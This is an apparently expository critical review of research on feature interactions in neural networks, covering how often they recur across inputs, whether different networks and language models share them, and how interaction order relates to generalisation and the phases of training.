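An explanation of a network's output for one motorbike may contain a large joint effect of the light, the front wheel and the mid frame. The network may use that combination to recognise motorbikes in general, or the effect may be an accident of this example. Li and Zhang test whether interactions represent anything the network has learned by checking whether they recur across inputs. Only a few of the possible sets of features are salient in each input, so a set that is salient by accident in one should rarely be salient in another.

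### Matching variables and measuring coverage

Two inputs can be compared only if their variables correspond. The seventh patch of one photograph may show an eye, while the seventh patch of another shows a wall. Li and Zhang therefore marked parts by hand and matched them by meaning. They used nine parts for each of 50 faces (forehead, both eyes, nose, both cheeks, mouth, chin and hair), nine for each of 100 motorbikes and eight for each of 20 birds. In tabular data the variables already correspond, because a column means the same thing in every row.

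The researchers then count how many inputs of a class each interaction is salient in, and put the k most frequent interactions on a list, D_k. The coverage of the list is

ρ(k) = average over inputs x of |D_k ∩ Ω_x| / |Ω_x|

where Ω_x is the set of salient interactions in input x. An input with 40 salient interactions, 30 of which are on the list, contributes 0.75 to the average.

Coverage can be high even if the network doesn't combine variables. A purely additive network with nine variables has only nine effects, so a list of nine covers them all.

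### The first test

Li and Zhang measured coverage for image classifiers, point-cloud classifiers and small networks trained on two tables, one of finished noughts-and-crosses games and one of Wi-Fi signal strengths that reveal which room a phone is in. They counted an interaction as salient if its effect exceeded 10% of the largest effect in the same input. Lists of 30 to 100 interactions usually covered at least 60–80% of the salient ones. With a 5% threshold, the lists needed 40 to 150 interactions.

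How impressive this is depends on how many interactions are possible. A random list of 100 would cover about 20% of the 511 possible AND interactions among nine variables, and 79% of the 127 possible among the seven variables in the Wi-Fi data. For noughts and crosses, Li and Zhang used only boards on which the player with crosses had filled the middle row. Those three squares were the same on every board, so one would expect interactions among them to recur. Li and Zhang did not compare their results with random sets in this test, though they did when they studied transfer between networks.

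They also checked whether an interaction pushes towards the same class each time it is salient. If it has a positive effect in n₊ inputs and a negative effect in n₋, their measure is

β = max(n₊, n₋) / (n₊ + n₋)

The average, weighted by how often each interaction was salient, was usually above 0.8. In PointNet, for example, the combination of light, front wheel and mid frame raised the motorbike score in all five examples shown, while the combination of handle, front wheel and front frame usually lowered it.

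An average of 0.8 is less impressive than it may seem, because the measure can't fall below 0.5 and equals 1 for any interaction that is salient in only one input. Positive effects are also probably more common than negative ones, since the output being explained is the log odds of the correct class and these networks were more than 95% accurate. If 80% of all salient effects were positive and their signs were otherwise random, frequent interactions would score about 0.8. Li and Zhang call the measure "discrimination power", but it is calculated for one class at a time and doesn't show whether the same interaction would favour a different class elsewhere.

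Their tests with corrupted data are more persuasive. Both coverage and the agreement of signs fell when they gave some of the Wi-Fi training examples random labels, and also when they mixed random noise into the inputs. The measures therefore depend on what a network has learned, and not only on the number of variables. However, coverage may have fallen partly because noisy training can shift interactions from low orders to higher ones, where there are more sets to choose from and a short list covers fewer of the interactions.

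### Coverage of 83% and 69%

In August 2026 Zhang and colleagues repeated the coverage test with both AND and OR interactions on two networks. A ResNet-50 detected glasses in photographs of celebrity faces from CelebA, and a PointNet classified objects from ShapeNet. A list of 100 interactions covered 83.0% of the salient interactions in 50 faces with glasses and 68.7% of those in 100 motorbikes.

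Nine variables have 1,022 possible AND and OR interactions, so a random list of 100 would cover only about 10%. But the lists contained the most frequent interactions, and the researchers appear to have scored each list on the same inputs they used to build it. That raises coverage even when nothing recurs, because the list includes coincidences in that sample. Coverage could rise much more if the interactions found are mostly simple, because only 90 of the 1,022 involve one or two variables, and a list of 100 has room for all of them.

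The next table compares the measured figures with four invented cases, each with 50 faces.

| Salient interactions in each face | List of 100 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 50, drawn at random from all 1,022 | Random | 10% |
| 50, drawn at random from all 1,022 | Most frequent in the same faces | 22% |
| 30 drawn at random from the 90 simple ones and 10 from the rest | Most frequent in the same faces | 77% |
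| Any number, but only five of the nine parts ever matter | Most frequent in the same faces | 100% |
| Measured for glasses | Most frequent | 83.0% |
| Measured for motorbikes | Most frequent | 68.7% |

Chance alone cannot explain the measured coverage, even allowing for how the lists were built. (For 100 motorbikes, chance would give 18% in the second row.) The low order of the interactions might explain much of it. In the third case, coverage is 77%, although a simple interaction that is salient in one face has only a one-in-three chance of being salient in another, and larger interactions hardly recur.

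The fourth case is also realistic for glasses. A network can detect them from the area around the eyes and nose, and may barely use the chin or hair. Five parts allow only 62 AND and OR interactions, so all of them fit on the list. Full coverage would then show that the network uses the same parts of every face, but not that it combines them in the same way.

Coverage is also a poor measure of how often a typical interaction recurs. If each face had 50 salient interactions, 83% coverage would mean that the average interaction on the list was salient in about 42% of the faces. With 20 per face, it would be about 17%.

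Zhang and colleagues give one coverage figure for all orders together, so their result does not show whether high-order interactions recur. A better test would build the list from half of the faces, score it on the other half and report each order separately. A baseline could come from shuffling the names of the nine parts independently in each face, which would keep the number and order of the interactions but destroy any correspondence in meaning. The difference between the real and the shuffled coverage would show how much of the coverage order cannot explain.

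The measured figures could also be too low, because the extraction may label the same behaviour as an AND interaction in one face and an OR interaction in another, which counts as a failure to recur.

In *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) measured how much the interactions in training inputs overlapped with those in test inputs of the same category. They concluded that high-order interactions generalise less well.

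### One pair of Go boards

Zhou and colleagues compare orders directly, but only in a single illustration. They extracted interactions from KataGo on one board and looked for them on another. Three interactions, each among three stones, also appeared on the second board, but one among eight stones did not. They use this to argue that simple patterns are common to many games and that high-order patterns are specific to one.

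The example is consistent with the researchers' view but is very weak evidence for it. If one of the four patterns fails to carry over and order has no effect on which one, it will be the eight-stone pattern a quarter of the time. The researchers also chose the example to illustrate their point, and they report no count over more boards.

A count would need care, because a large pattern has fewer chances to reappear. Suppose that two boards share seven of the ten selected stones. Then 35 of the 120 possible sets of three are present on both boards, but no set of eight is, so no eight-stone interaction could reappear, whatever the network had learned. A fair test would include only sets whose stones are all present on both boards, and compare how often they are salient again at each order. Even then, a pattern could fail to be salient again because the other stones differ and change its value.

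### Interactions that keep their sign

Researchers outside Zhang's group have studied recurrence with a different definition of interaction. In *Can I trust you more?*, Tsang, Sun and colleagues (2018) introduced Mahé, a method that tests whether an interaction is context-free, meaning that its effect has the same sign wherever it occurs. Mahé makes many slightly altered copies of an input, trains a small network to match the original model's outputs on them, and finds interactions in the small network's weights. It then fits a separate function to each interaction to measure its effect.

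The interactions almost always kept the same sign from one sentence to another. In a recurrent network that classified film reviews, "not" with "good" had a negative effect in 96.7% of the 213 sentences in which Mahé detected the interaction, and "not" with "miss" had a positive effect in 97.7% of 133 sentences. The researchers also studied eight word pairs in an English–French translation model, such as "this" and "event", which call for "cet" because the French noun is masculine and begins with a vowel. The effect favoured "cet" in all 209 sentences.

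Mahé also goes beyond counting coverage and signs by running an experiment. The researchers retrained the model to reverse an interaction's sign around a single input, and the sign nearly always reversed at the other inputs too. For the eight translation pairs, at least 93% of the effects now opposed "cet". If each sentence had its own mechanism, a change made at one should not spread so reliably to the rest.

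Retraining can also have broad side effects. The translation model's score on a standard quality measure fell by an average of 2.7%, and the sentiment model's accuracy fell by 1.5%, so retraining preserved most of what the models had learned. Checking whether unrelated word pairs kept their signs would show more precisely how targeted the change was.

An interaction's sign can be consistent across inputs but still hard to interpret. In the sentiment model, the interaction between "too" and "bad" was positive, which the researchers call a misbehaviour. But the interaction between "bad" and "worst" was also positive in 95.5% of 44 sentences, probably because the words' effects overlap and not because they form a phrase with its own meaning.

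The clearest example of a larger interaction that recurs comes from a network trained to predict how strongly a protein binds to a DNA sequence. The explanation method Mahé found an interaction among the six letters CACGTG 94 times in the test data, always with a positive effect. CACGTG is a known binding site, so using all six letters helps the network predict binding strength.

These 94 cases include only sequences in which Mahé detected the interaction, so they do not show how often it was missing. Tsang, Cheng and colleagues (2020) tested a similar network in *Feature Interaction Interpretability*, and their method found the interaction in 97.3% of the 187 places where CACGTG appeared. A high-order interaction can therefore recur across inputs. However, both methods infer the set of letters from the weights of a small network and do not measure the Harsanyi dividend of all six, so smaller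 interactions among the same letters may account for part of the effect.

### Interactions that recur across records

The same 2020 paper introduced GLIDER, a method for finding recurring interactions in recommender systems and testing whether they are useful. The source model, AutoInt, predicts whether a user will click on an advertisement. The researchers took 1,000 records from each of two large public datasets, Criteo and Avazu, found the interactions in each record separately, and counted how often the same set of columns appeared.

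The most frequent interaction appeared in 691 records on Criteo and 525 on Avazu. The researchers calculated that a top count above 25 on Criteo or 71 on Avazu would be unlikely to arise by chance, assuming that interactions have at most three variables.

Five of the ten most frequent interactions on Avazu had more than two variables. They recurred less often than the top pair:

| Columns that interact | Records out of 1,000 |
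|---|---|
| Device's internet address, hour | 525 |
| Device identifier, device's internet address, hour | 235 |
| Device's internet address, device model, hour | 203 |
| Device identifier, device's internet address, device model, hour | 179 |

The comparison needs a separate chance baseline for each order. Avazu has 23 columns, which form 253 pairs but 8,855 sets of four, so a given set of four is much less likely to recur by chance than a given pair. However, all three larger sets in the table contain the top pair, so the detector may be adding columns to one strong pairwise interaction, especially since the device identifier and the IP address both help to identify the user.

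To test whether the interactions were useful, the researchers added the frequent ones to five recommender models as new columns. Each new column had one value for every sufficiently common combination of the original values, such as a particular address at a particular hour. They used 40 interactions for Criteo and 10 for Avazu. Because the extra columns make a model larger, the researchers compared the results with those of models enlarged to about the same size in another way. The table gives the results on Criteo as the probability that a model ranks a random clicked advertisement above a random unclicked one.

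| Model | Original | Enlarged | With recurring interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide&Deep | 0.8069 | 0.8072 | 0.8080 |
| DeepFM | 0.8079 | 0.8080 | 0.8097 |
| Deep&Cross | 0.8076 | 0.8081 | 0.8086 |
| xDeepFM | 0.8084 | 0.8088 | 0.8097 |
| AutoInt | 0.8083 | 0.8087 | 0.8090 |

The gains are small, but researchers in this field consider an improvement of 0.001 worthwhile. Four of the five models gained at least that much over the original version, but only DeepFM gained that much over the enlarged version. On Avazu the changes were negligible, between −0.0001 and +0.0003.

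This is a stricter test than counting, because the new columns have to improve predictions for records that were not used to find the interactions. It does not show that the counting step chose especially good interactions. Adding 40 random combinations of columns, with the same numbers of pairs and larger sets, would have been a useful control. The results also do not separate the contribution of pairs from that of larger sets.

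### Why free text is harder

Sentences have no parts that correspond across inputs, as the front wheel or the hour column does. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026), for example, chooses ten words separately from each prompt, skipping articles, prepositions and conjunctions in longer prompts. The third variable may be "inflation" in one prompt and "vaccine" in the next. Comparing interactions across prompts by the variables' positions would therefore be meaningless, and comparing them by word would rarely produce a match.

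Matching words by identity and order partly solves the problem. Under Mahé's rule, "not" and "bad" form the same interaction in "this is not bad" and "this does not seem that bad". Tsang and colleagues used the same rule to measure how often word interactions recur. They collected candidates from one set of film reviews, then tested each one on 40 sentences containing the same words in the same order from another set. "Never" and "fails" interacted in 36 of the 40 sentences, "not" and "good" in 27, and "not" and "bad" in 25. Unlike the face and motorbike lists, these candidates were scored on different texts from the ones they came from. But the figures come from the ten most consistent interactions, so a typical word pair would interact less consistently.

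This approach works for common pairs but becomes impractical for larger sets, because few sentences contain the same six words in the same order. Researchers could instead match words by meaning or grammatical role, such as by treating "not good" and "never great" as the same negation. The result would depend on how broadly they define each role.

Li and Zhang extracted interactions from text but did not calculate a coverage score for them. One of their sentences, "It is not too fast and not too slow," allows a small test because the pair "not" and "too" occurs twice. The pair supports a positive reading both times, with effects of 6.49 and 4.87.

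Interactions between the same words can change when the surrounding text changes. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, gave language models the same multiple-choice question in two equivalent templates, which could differ only in whether a heading read "Answers" or "ANSWERS". The input variables were the words of the question and its options, so they were the same in both templates. In one example, the effect of the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, while the effect of the interaction between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

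When changing the template altered the model's answer, about half of the salient interactions reversed sign. Only 2.7–6.8% kept the same sign and stayed between half and twice their original size. Most interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same, and high-order interactions tended to change the most.

Unrelated effects would have a reversal rate of one half if positive and negative signs were equally common. Some of this instability may come from the extraction rather than the model, since Chen and colleagues got very different lists from two runs on the same network and sentences. Repeating the extraction with an unchanged prompt would show how much of the instability remains.

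## Do different networks learn the same interactions?

When the same interaction appears in different networks, Zhang's group takes this as evidence that it reflects the task rather than a peculiarity of one network's training or of one extraction run.

Interactions can be compared even between networks with different architectures. Such networks have no matching neurons or layers, but they can receive the same input, masked in the same way, so an interaction between "not" and "good" involves the same input variables in both.

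This evidence concerns only the networks' outputs on the masked states, which completely determine the Harsanyi dividends. Two networks with the same outputs on those states therefore have the same dividends, even if they compute the outputs by quite different steps.

### Comparing networks one at a time

In their 2023 study, Li and Zhang extracted interactions from each network separately. Some pairs of networks had the same architecture but different random starting weights, and others had different architectures. For each input, they calculated

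overlap = |Ω₁ ∩ Ω₂| / |Ω₁|

where Ω₁ and Ω₂ are the sets of salient interactions in the first and second networks. They kept the second network's threshold at 5% of its largest effect and raised the first network's threshold from 5% to 30%. The overlap rose from about 0.5 to as much as 0.95, so stronger interactions were more likely to appear in both networks. Random sets of the same sizes usually overlapped by less than 0.05.

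However, the random sets are not matched to the real interactions by order, so low order may explain much of the overlap, as with the faces and motorbikes. Nine variables form 511 non-empty sets, of which 45 contain only one or two variables. If two unrelated networks each had 30 salient interactions drawn at random from those 45 sets, their overlap would average 67%, compared with 6% if they were drawn from all 511. A fairer baseline would use random sets with the same mix of orders as the real ones. The overlap measure also leaves out sign, so an interaction counts as common to both networks even if it supports the correct class in one and opposes it in the other.

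### Extracting from several networks at once

Chen and colleagues found less agreement than they wanted when they extracted interactions separately, which is unsurprising given that two runs on the same network produced very different lists. Their solution is to extract from all the networks together. For m networks, the method minimises

Σ_S ( max_i |I_and^(i)(S)| + max_i |I_or^(i)(S)| ) + α · Σ_i Σ_S ( |I_and^(i)(S)| + |I_or^(i)(S)| )

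where I^(i)(S) is the effect of the set S in network i, and max_i picks the largest value among the m networks. As before, the method can adjust only how each network's output divides into AND and OR parts.

The first term counts only the largest effect for each set. If one network has an effect of size 3, the others can have effects of up to size 3 for the same set without increasing this term. The second term adds up the sizes of all the effects and multiplies the sum by a weight α between 0 and 1. Without it, the method could fill the explanations with redundant effects that the first term does not count.

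Suppose two networks each have one effect of size 1. The loss is 1 + 2α if both effects belong to the same set and 2 + 2α if they belong to different sets. With α = 0.2, these losses are 1.4 and 2.4. The loss depends only on absolute sizes, so effects of +1 and −1 on the same set give the same loss as two effects of +1.

Chen and colleagues also assume that well-trained networks divide their outputs in similar ways. They give all the networks a common division and let each one deviate from it by a limited amount.

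The experiments used three pairs of networks: two sizes of BERT on film reviews, the language models LLaMA and OPT-1.3B on predicting the next word, and the image classifiers ResNet-20 and VGG-16 on recognising the handwritten digit 3. In all three pairs, joint extraction found more shared interactions than separate extraction, and low-order interactions were more likely to be shared than high-order ones. In one film review, 25 of the 50 strongest interactions were shared under joint extraction, compared with 16 under separate extraction.

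The improvement was greatest for the two BERT models. The interactions extracted separately from LLaMA and OPT-1.3B were already more similar. Chen and colleagues suggest, as only a partial explanation, that larger language models are better at discarding wrongly learned interactions.

### How much agreement the joint loss creates

The nine extra shared interactions in that review came from changing the method, since the networks and their outputs stayed the same. Some of this gain may be a legitimate correction. A sum of two variables has two equally good descriptions, so two identical additive networks could appear to share nothing under separate extraction. Joint extraction would give both the same description.

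But the first term of the loss can also make unrelated networks look alike. In the next table, network A outputs 1 when the first variable is present, and network B outputs 1 when the second is present. Both descriptions reproduce every output exactly.

| Effect | Simple description: A | Simple description: B | Alternative: A | Alternative: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First variable | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
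| Second variable | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both (AND) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Either (OR) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first term equals 2 for both descriptions. The networks share no sets in the simple description but all four in the alternative, two of them with the same sign, even though the networks respond to different variables. Any positive α correctly favors the simple description, because the alternative has twice the total effect. Ten variables allow far more ways to move effects between sets, and nobody has shown that a small α always prevents false agreement.

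Chen and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 1 on the BERT models. Agreement fell as α rose, while sparsity hardly changed, so the amount of agreement depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses. They could measure how much agreement the loss alone creates by shuffling the names of one network's variables before joint extraction. Any agreement beyond chance would then come from the loss or from a similar mix of interaction orders.

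Statisticians have studied the same kind of penalty in linear regression. Negahban and Wainwright (2009), in *Simultaneous support recovery in high dimensions*, considered two regressions that each depend on a few variables, some of them common to both. They compared the joint penalty with fitting each regression separately by the LASSO. For random normally distributed data, the amount of data the joint method needs, relative to separate fits, is

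(4 − 3q) / 2

where q is the fraction of relevant variables that the two regressions have in common. With complete overlap, the joint method needs half as much data. With no overlap, it needs twice as much, and the two methods break even at q = 2/3. This threshold does not carry over to interactions, which researchers compute from all the masked outputs and not from a noisy sample. The general warning does carry over, however: the penalty works well when the things being compared really are alike, which is what a study of agreement is supposed to find out.

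*A Dirty Model for Multiple Sparse Regression* (2011) addresses this problem by writing each set of coefficients as a shared part plus a private part and penalising the two differently, so that regressions can overlap but don't have to. Splitting the interaction effects in a similar way would reduce the penalty for differences between networks.

### Sixteen language models

In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (June 2026), Siyu Lou and colleagues compared 16 open language models without the joint loss. The models range from BERT-large to newer ones such as Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Phi-4, and the largest has about 14 billion parameters. The researchers took 20 prompts from financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia articles, and chose ten words in each prompt as input variables. They compared only selected pairs of models because testing every pair would have taken too much computation.

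An interaction counts as shared only if it is salient in both models and has the same sign in both. For every model, most of the salient interactions were not shared. The average number per prompt was 2 to 22 for shared interactions, depending on the model, and 58 to 78 for those not shared.

Both ends of these ranges add up to 80, which suggests that each model had about 80 salient interactions per prompt. Two random lists of 80, drawn from the 2,046 possible AND and OR effects, would share about three sets, about half of them with matching signs. The lowest count is close to chance and the highest is far above it. Order again accounts for part of the difference. If half of each list came from the 110 effects of order one or two, unrelated lists would share about 15 sets, roughly eight of them with matching signs.

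The counts could also understate how much the models agree. If two runs on the same model shared only 25 of 80 interactions, 22 shared between two models would be close to the most we could expect. Lou and colleagues don't report repeated runs on the same model, so we don't know how many interactions such runs would share.

Shared interactions were stronger on average and mostly of low order, and they cancelled each other less. Lou and colleagues measure cancellation with the uncancelled-effect ratio

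ρ = |Σ I(S)| / Σ |I(S)|

with both sums over the same group of interactions. The ratio is 1 if all the effects have the same sign and 0 if they cancel completely. It was higher for shared interactions, and Lou and colleagues conclude that the others behave more like noise.

The same-sign rule would produce part of this difference even if the signs in the two models were independent. In that case, if 70% of the effects in each model are positive and all effects are the same size, ρ is about 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for all interactions. The signs match in 0.49 + 0.09 = 58% of cases, and 84% of the matching effects are positive, so ρ for these effects is about 0.69. Effects also tend to cancel less in a small group than in a large one. With random signs and equal sizes, the average ρ is about 0.25 for ten effects and about 0.10 for 70.

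Effects that cancel each other may be meaningful rather than noise. In the phrase "not very good", the positive effect of "good" and the negative interaction between "not" and "good" largely offset each other, but together they represent how negation works.

### What kappa measures

The study's main result uses a measure called κ (kappa). For each prompt, the researchers add up one model's shared effects to get v_shared and its other effects to get v_non. They then calculate

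κ = average over prompts of |v_shared| / (|v_shared| + |v_non|)

and average the results for the two models. Among the more advanced models, κ was between 60.99% and 77.46% on the financial texts. It was lower for older or weaker models such as BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and Falcon-7B, and the pattern on Wikipedia text was similar. A figure caption in the paper describes the higher range as more than two thirds of the prediction score, although its lower end is below that.

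κ sums the effects before taking absolute values, so non-shared effects that cancel each other can make κ high. The table shows an invented model with 80 salient interactions. Ten are shared, each with an effect of +0.3, so v_shared is 3. The other 70 each have an effect of magnitude 0.2, and only their signs differ between the rows.

| Non-shared effects: positive | Non-shared effects: negative | v_non | κ |
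|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0 | 14.0 | 18% |
| 38 | 32 | 1.2 | 71% |
| 35 | 35 | 0 | 100% |

In the second row, κ falls within the range reported for advanced models, although only 12.5% of the interactions are shared and these account for 18% of the total absolute effect. In the third row, κ is 100% with the same ten shared interactions. A high κ therefore means either that the non-shared interactions have little total absolute effect or that their effects nearly cancel on the full input. Researchers could tell these cases apart by reporting the shared interactions' fraction of the total absolute effect, which does not depend on signs.

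κ also isn't strictly a share of the prediction score. If the signs in the second row were reversed, v_non would be −1.2 and κ would still be 71%, but the shared effects would add up to 3 while the combined effect would be only 1.8. Shared effects can also differ greatly in size between models, since an interaction of +0.1 in one and +3 in the other counts as shared in both.

The choice of target token also favours agreement. For each pair of models, Lou and colleagues ranked the candidate next tokens by each model's score, added the two ranks, and chose the token with the lowest total. This lets them compare the same output in both models, but it selects tokens that both models consider likely, so the effects in both tend to add up to a high score. Strong models may more often agree on a likely token, which could explain some of their higher κ. Repeating the analysis on tokens that only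 one model favours would show whether the models still share interactions when they disagree.

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with a DeepSeek model based on Llama, and Phi-4 with a DeepSeek model based on Qwen. They also required matching signs, and explained the token that both models gave the highest probability. They reported the shared fraction of positive and negative effects separately at each order instead of κ, so cancellation between signs cannot inflate the figures. First- and second-order interactions had the highest shared fractions. They drew no strong conclusions about orders 8 to 10, where there were so few interactions that one or two could change a percentage greatly.

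Neither study includes closed frontier models or any open model with much more than 14 billion parameters, so "advanced" refers only to the models tested. Both explain only how a model chooses a single token, not how it produces a whole answer.

### Accurate models with different interactions

Accurate networks can have different interactions. In *Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied Rashomon sets, which are groups of models with nearly equal accuracy. To measure the interaction of two features, they took the rise in a model's error when both features are replaced with random values and subtracted the rises when each is replaced alone.

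One study took a small network that predicts whether defendants will reoffend and searched for variants with almost the same error by multiplying its inputs by adjustable factors. Across these variants, the interaction between age and prior offences ranged from −0.0012 to +0.0020, so even its sign was not fixed. Changing the random starting weights instead gave a range of only about −0.00001 to +0.00001. For the five pairs of features involving age, the range found by the search was about 85 to 205 times as wide as the range from changing the starting weights.

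Networks with similar accuracy but different interactions therefore exist, but ordinary training may rarely produce them. The comparison is not exact, since the search looked for extremes. Still, it suggests that networks might also learn similar interactions because they are trained in similar ways, even when the task allows other solutions.

The type of model matters too. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that models that make the same predictions can differ in which features matter, for instance when one is built from decision trees and the other is linear. Lou and colleagues argue that shared architecture is unlikely to explain their results, because high values of κ also occur between model families. But all 16 models are transformers, and much of their training text probably comes from similar sources.

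*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes a way to separate disagreement between models from instability in the explanation method, in this case SHAP, which is widely used to estimate Shapley values. The researchers first changed the random seed used to train the model while keeping the explainer fixed, then changed the explainer's seed while keeping the model fixed. Retraining the model generally caused more disagreement on small datasets, but changing the explainer's seed caused more on two larger ones.

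The same design would work for interactions. Researchers could extract interactions twice from each network, then compare the agreement between runs with the agreement between networks at each order. If two networks agree about as well as two runs on one network, the method cannot distinguish them. Much better agreement between runs would mean that the networks differ by more than extraction noise explains.

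## Do high-order interactions generalise worse, and when are they learned?

Two networks trained on the same examples may share an interaction because it is useful on new inputs, or because both learned the same chance pattern in those examples. Training them on different examples makes the second explanation less likely, and Quanshi Zhang's group has used this idea to build a test of generalisation.

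### One network for each half of the data

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues divided the training images of Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 categories, into two equal halves with no image in common. They trained a VGG-16 classifier on each half. (The paper's main text describes the second half as "the testing set", but its methods section shows that both halves came from the training set.) An interaction in the first network counts as generalisable if, for the same image, it is also salient in the second network and has the same sign. For each order and each sign, the researchers calculated

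generalisable share = total effect of generalisable interactions / total effect of all salient interactions

After 256 epochs (passes through the training data), the share was over 70% at order one but 32.75% at order six. Overall, 42.7% of the positive effect was generalisable, compared with 31.6% of the negative effect.

Low-order effects are more likely to pass the test by chance, which could explain much of the difference between orders. Suppose the second network were unrelated to the first but had salient positive effects for seven of the ten image patches and for 10 of the 210 sets of six patches. A positive first-order effect would then pass 70% of the time, and a positive sixth-order effect about 5% of the time. With these invented figures, the result at order six would be far more impressive than the result at order one.

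The size of an interaction also affects whether two networks appear to share it. An interaction just above the threshold in one network can fall below it in the other, and Li and Zhang found that networks shared strong interactions more often than weak ones. If high-order interactions are individually smaller, their size will make them less likely to be shared. Comparing interactions of similar size at each order would remove this problem.

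The difference between positive and negative effects could arise because positive effects are probably more common. If 57.5% of the second network's salient effects were positive and signs matched at random, positive effects would pass 1.35 times as often as negative ones, the ratio that Zhang and colleagues found.

A useful control would be to train two networks on the same half of the data, starting from different random weights. They would still disagree because of randomness in training and in the extraction. If they also shared only a third of their sixth-order effect, the low figure would not be due to unseen data.

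The test also cannot detect biases that both halves of the data share. If nearly every photograph of a camel in the collection shows sand, both networks may learn an interaction between the hump and the sand. That interaction would count as generalisable but fail on a photograph of a camel in a zoo. Training the second network on separately collected photographs would be a harder test.

### Older evidence

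The claim that high-order interactions generalise worse predates this test. Zhou and colleagues, in their work on generalisation, averaged the effect of each interaction over the training examples of a class and again over its test examples. They then compared the two lists of averages using

similarity = Σ min(training, test) / Σ max(training, test)

with positive and negative effects entered separately. The similarity is 1 if the lists are identical. It fell as order rose, and Junpeng Zhang and colleagues found the same in 2024 with other image classifiers.

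This measure falls whenever effects vary a lot between examples, even without overfitting. If an order's true averages were all zero and only independent, normally distributed sampling error remained, the similarity would be about 0.17 for any two groups of examples. Comparing two groups of test examples would show how much of the fall is specific to training data.

The earlier evidence also includes findings that networks trained on wrong labels have stronger high-order interactions and that these interactions are less stable under noise. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Three-Phase Dynamics of Generalization Power of a DNN*, criticise both findings as not rigorous enough. Neither shows which interactions fail on new data. They therefore tested each salient interaction against a second network, as in the August 2026 study, but trained that network on the test set. In most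 of their image and text models, a smaller share of interactions generalised at high orders than at low orders.

### From middle orders to low ones and back

As the measurements by Ren and colleagues showed, an untrained network has mostly middle-order interactions. Junpeng Zhang and colleagues explain this by treating each effect as random noise of the same typical size. The total strength at each order is then proportional to the number of possible sets, which for ten variables peaks at order five. (If the noise grows with order, the peak only moves to order six.)

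In the 2024 account, training then has two phases. Middle- and high-order interactions first fade while low-order ones grow, and then the network gradually learns interactions of higher and higher order. Junpeng Zhang and colleagues saw this sequence in classifiers of images, text and 3D point clouds. The August 2026 study is consistent with it, since the effect was concentrated in orders one and two after eight epochs.

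Junpeng Zhang and colleagues set the boundary between the first and second phases at the epoch when the gap between training loss and test loss began to widen, a standard sign of overfitting. The second phase therefore coincides with the start of overfitting partly by definition. They could have located the turning point from the interactions alone and then compared it with the gap. They also note that test accuracy keeps rising in the second phase, so the network is still learning something useful while higher-order interactions return.

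They also mislabelled 0.17% of the training images and found that the networks used much higher-order interactions for these images than for ordinary ones. This is probably because a pair of patches from a mislabelled image also appears in many correctly labelled images, where linking the pair to the wrong label would cause errors. To memorise one exception, the network needs a combination of patches that hardly any other image contains.

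### Training as the removal of noise

Later in 2024, Ren and colleagues proposed a mathematical explanation of the two phases. They treat a network in training as if random noise disturbed its parameters, and they assume that this noise shrinks as training proceeds. At each stage, the network's interactions are the effects w_T that minimise

average over S of (y_S − Σ_{T ⊆ S} w_T)² + σ² · Σ_T 2^|T| · w_T²

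Here y_S is the fully trained network's output when only the variables in S are unmasked, and σ² is the noise level. The first term measures how closely the effects reproduce these outputs. The second is the extra error caused by noise, which doubles with each variable added to the interaction.

High-order effects have another disadvantage. All k variables of an interaction are present in only one masked state in 2^k, so leaving out a high-order effect costs little. For a single interaction fitted alone, the minimum is at

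w = w* / (1 + 4^k · σ²)

where w* is its final size. The table gives w as a percentage of w* at three noise levels.

| Order | σ² = 0.01 | σ² = 0.0001 | σ² = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 61% | 99% | 100% |
| 6 | 2% | 71% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 1% | 49% |

As the noise falls, low-order interactions appear before high-order ones. Ren and colleagues explain the first phase of training as the network's move from its random starting point to the solution for high noise, and the second phase as the change in that solution as the noise falls.

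The predicted distributions matched the measured ones well, but Ren and colleagues made a close match easier by taking the final effects from the trained network and choosing the value of σ² that fitted best at each stage. The theory also treats correct and overfitted interactions alike, so a ten-variable rule that held for every possible input would still appear last. The proof can therefore explain why networks learn high-order interactions late, but not why those interactions should generalise worse.

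### The three-phase account

He et al. measured the share of salient effects that generalise at each stage of training, and used it to split the second phase in two, making three phases overall. In the first phase, the share rises as noise disappears and the network learns simple interactions. In the second, the network adds interactions of increasing order that are less and less likely to generalise, and the test loss falls more slowly than the training loss. In the third, nearly all the new interactions are of high order and most do not generalise. The training loss still falls, but the test loss stays level or rises.

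He et al. suggest using this pattern to decide when to stop training. Held-out loss already gives a similar signal with much less computation, so interactions would be worth computing only if they revealed overfitting earlier.

The generalisable share also depends on the second network. A test set is usually smaller than a training set, so a network trained on it may miss useful interactions. He and colleagues therefore tried several such networks and counted an interaction as generalisable if any of them had it. Adding networks can only raise the share, partly by coincidence. If each network has a 5% chance of an accidental match, ten independent networks have about a 40% chance of at least one. He and colleagues accept that no clear boundary separates generalisable from non-generalisable interactions.

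Their paper reads like an unfinished draft, with placeholders where it should refer to appendices. It lists experiments on a fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter Llama model, but the researchers write in the conclusion that they did not evaluate any model above one billion parameters. They also describe the three phases as an observation without a proof.

### Two distributions over order

*Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (February 2025) proposes that generalisable interactions weaken steadily as order increases. It proposes that non-generalisable interactions have a spindle-shaped distribution, strongest at middle orders and weak at low and high orders, and that their positive and negative effects largely cancel out.

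The researchers based this partly on how the distribution changed during training. Just before the loss gap widened, the distribution declined with order, and the changes afterwards formed a spindle, largest at the middle orders. But they measured these changes as absolute differences, so a fall in strength at some order counts as a new interaction, just as a rise does.

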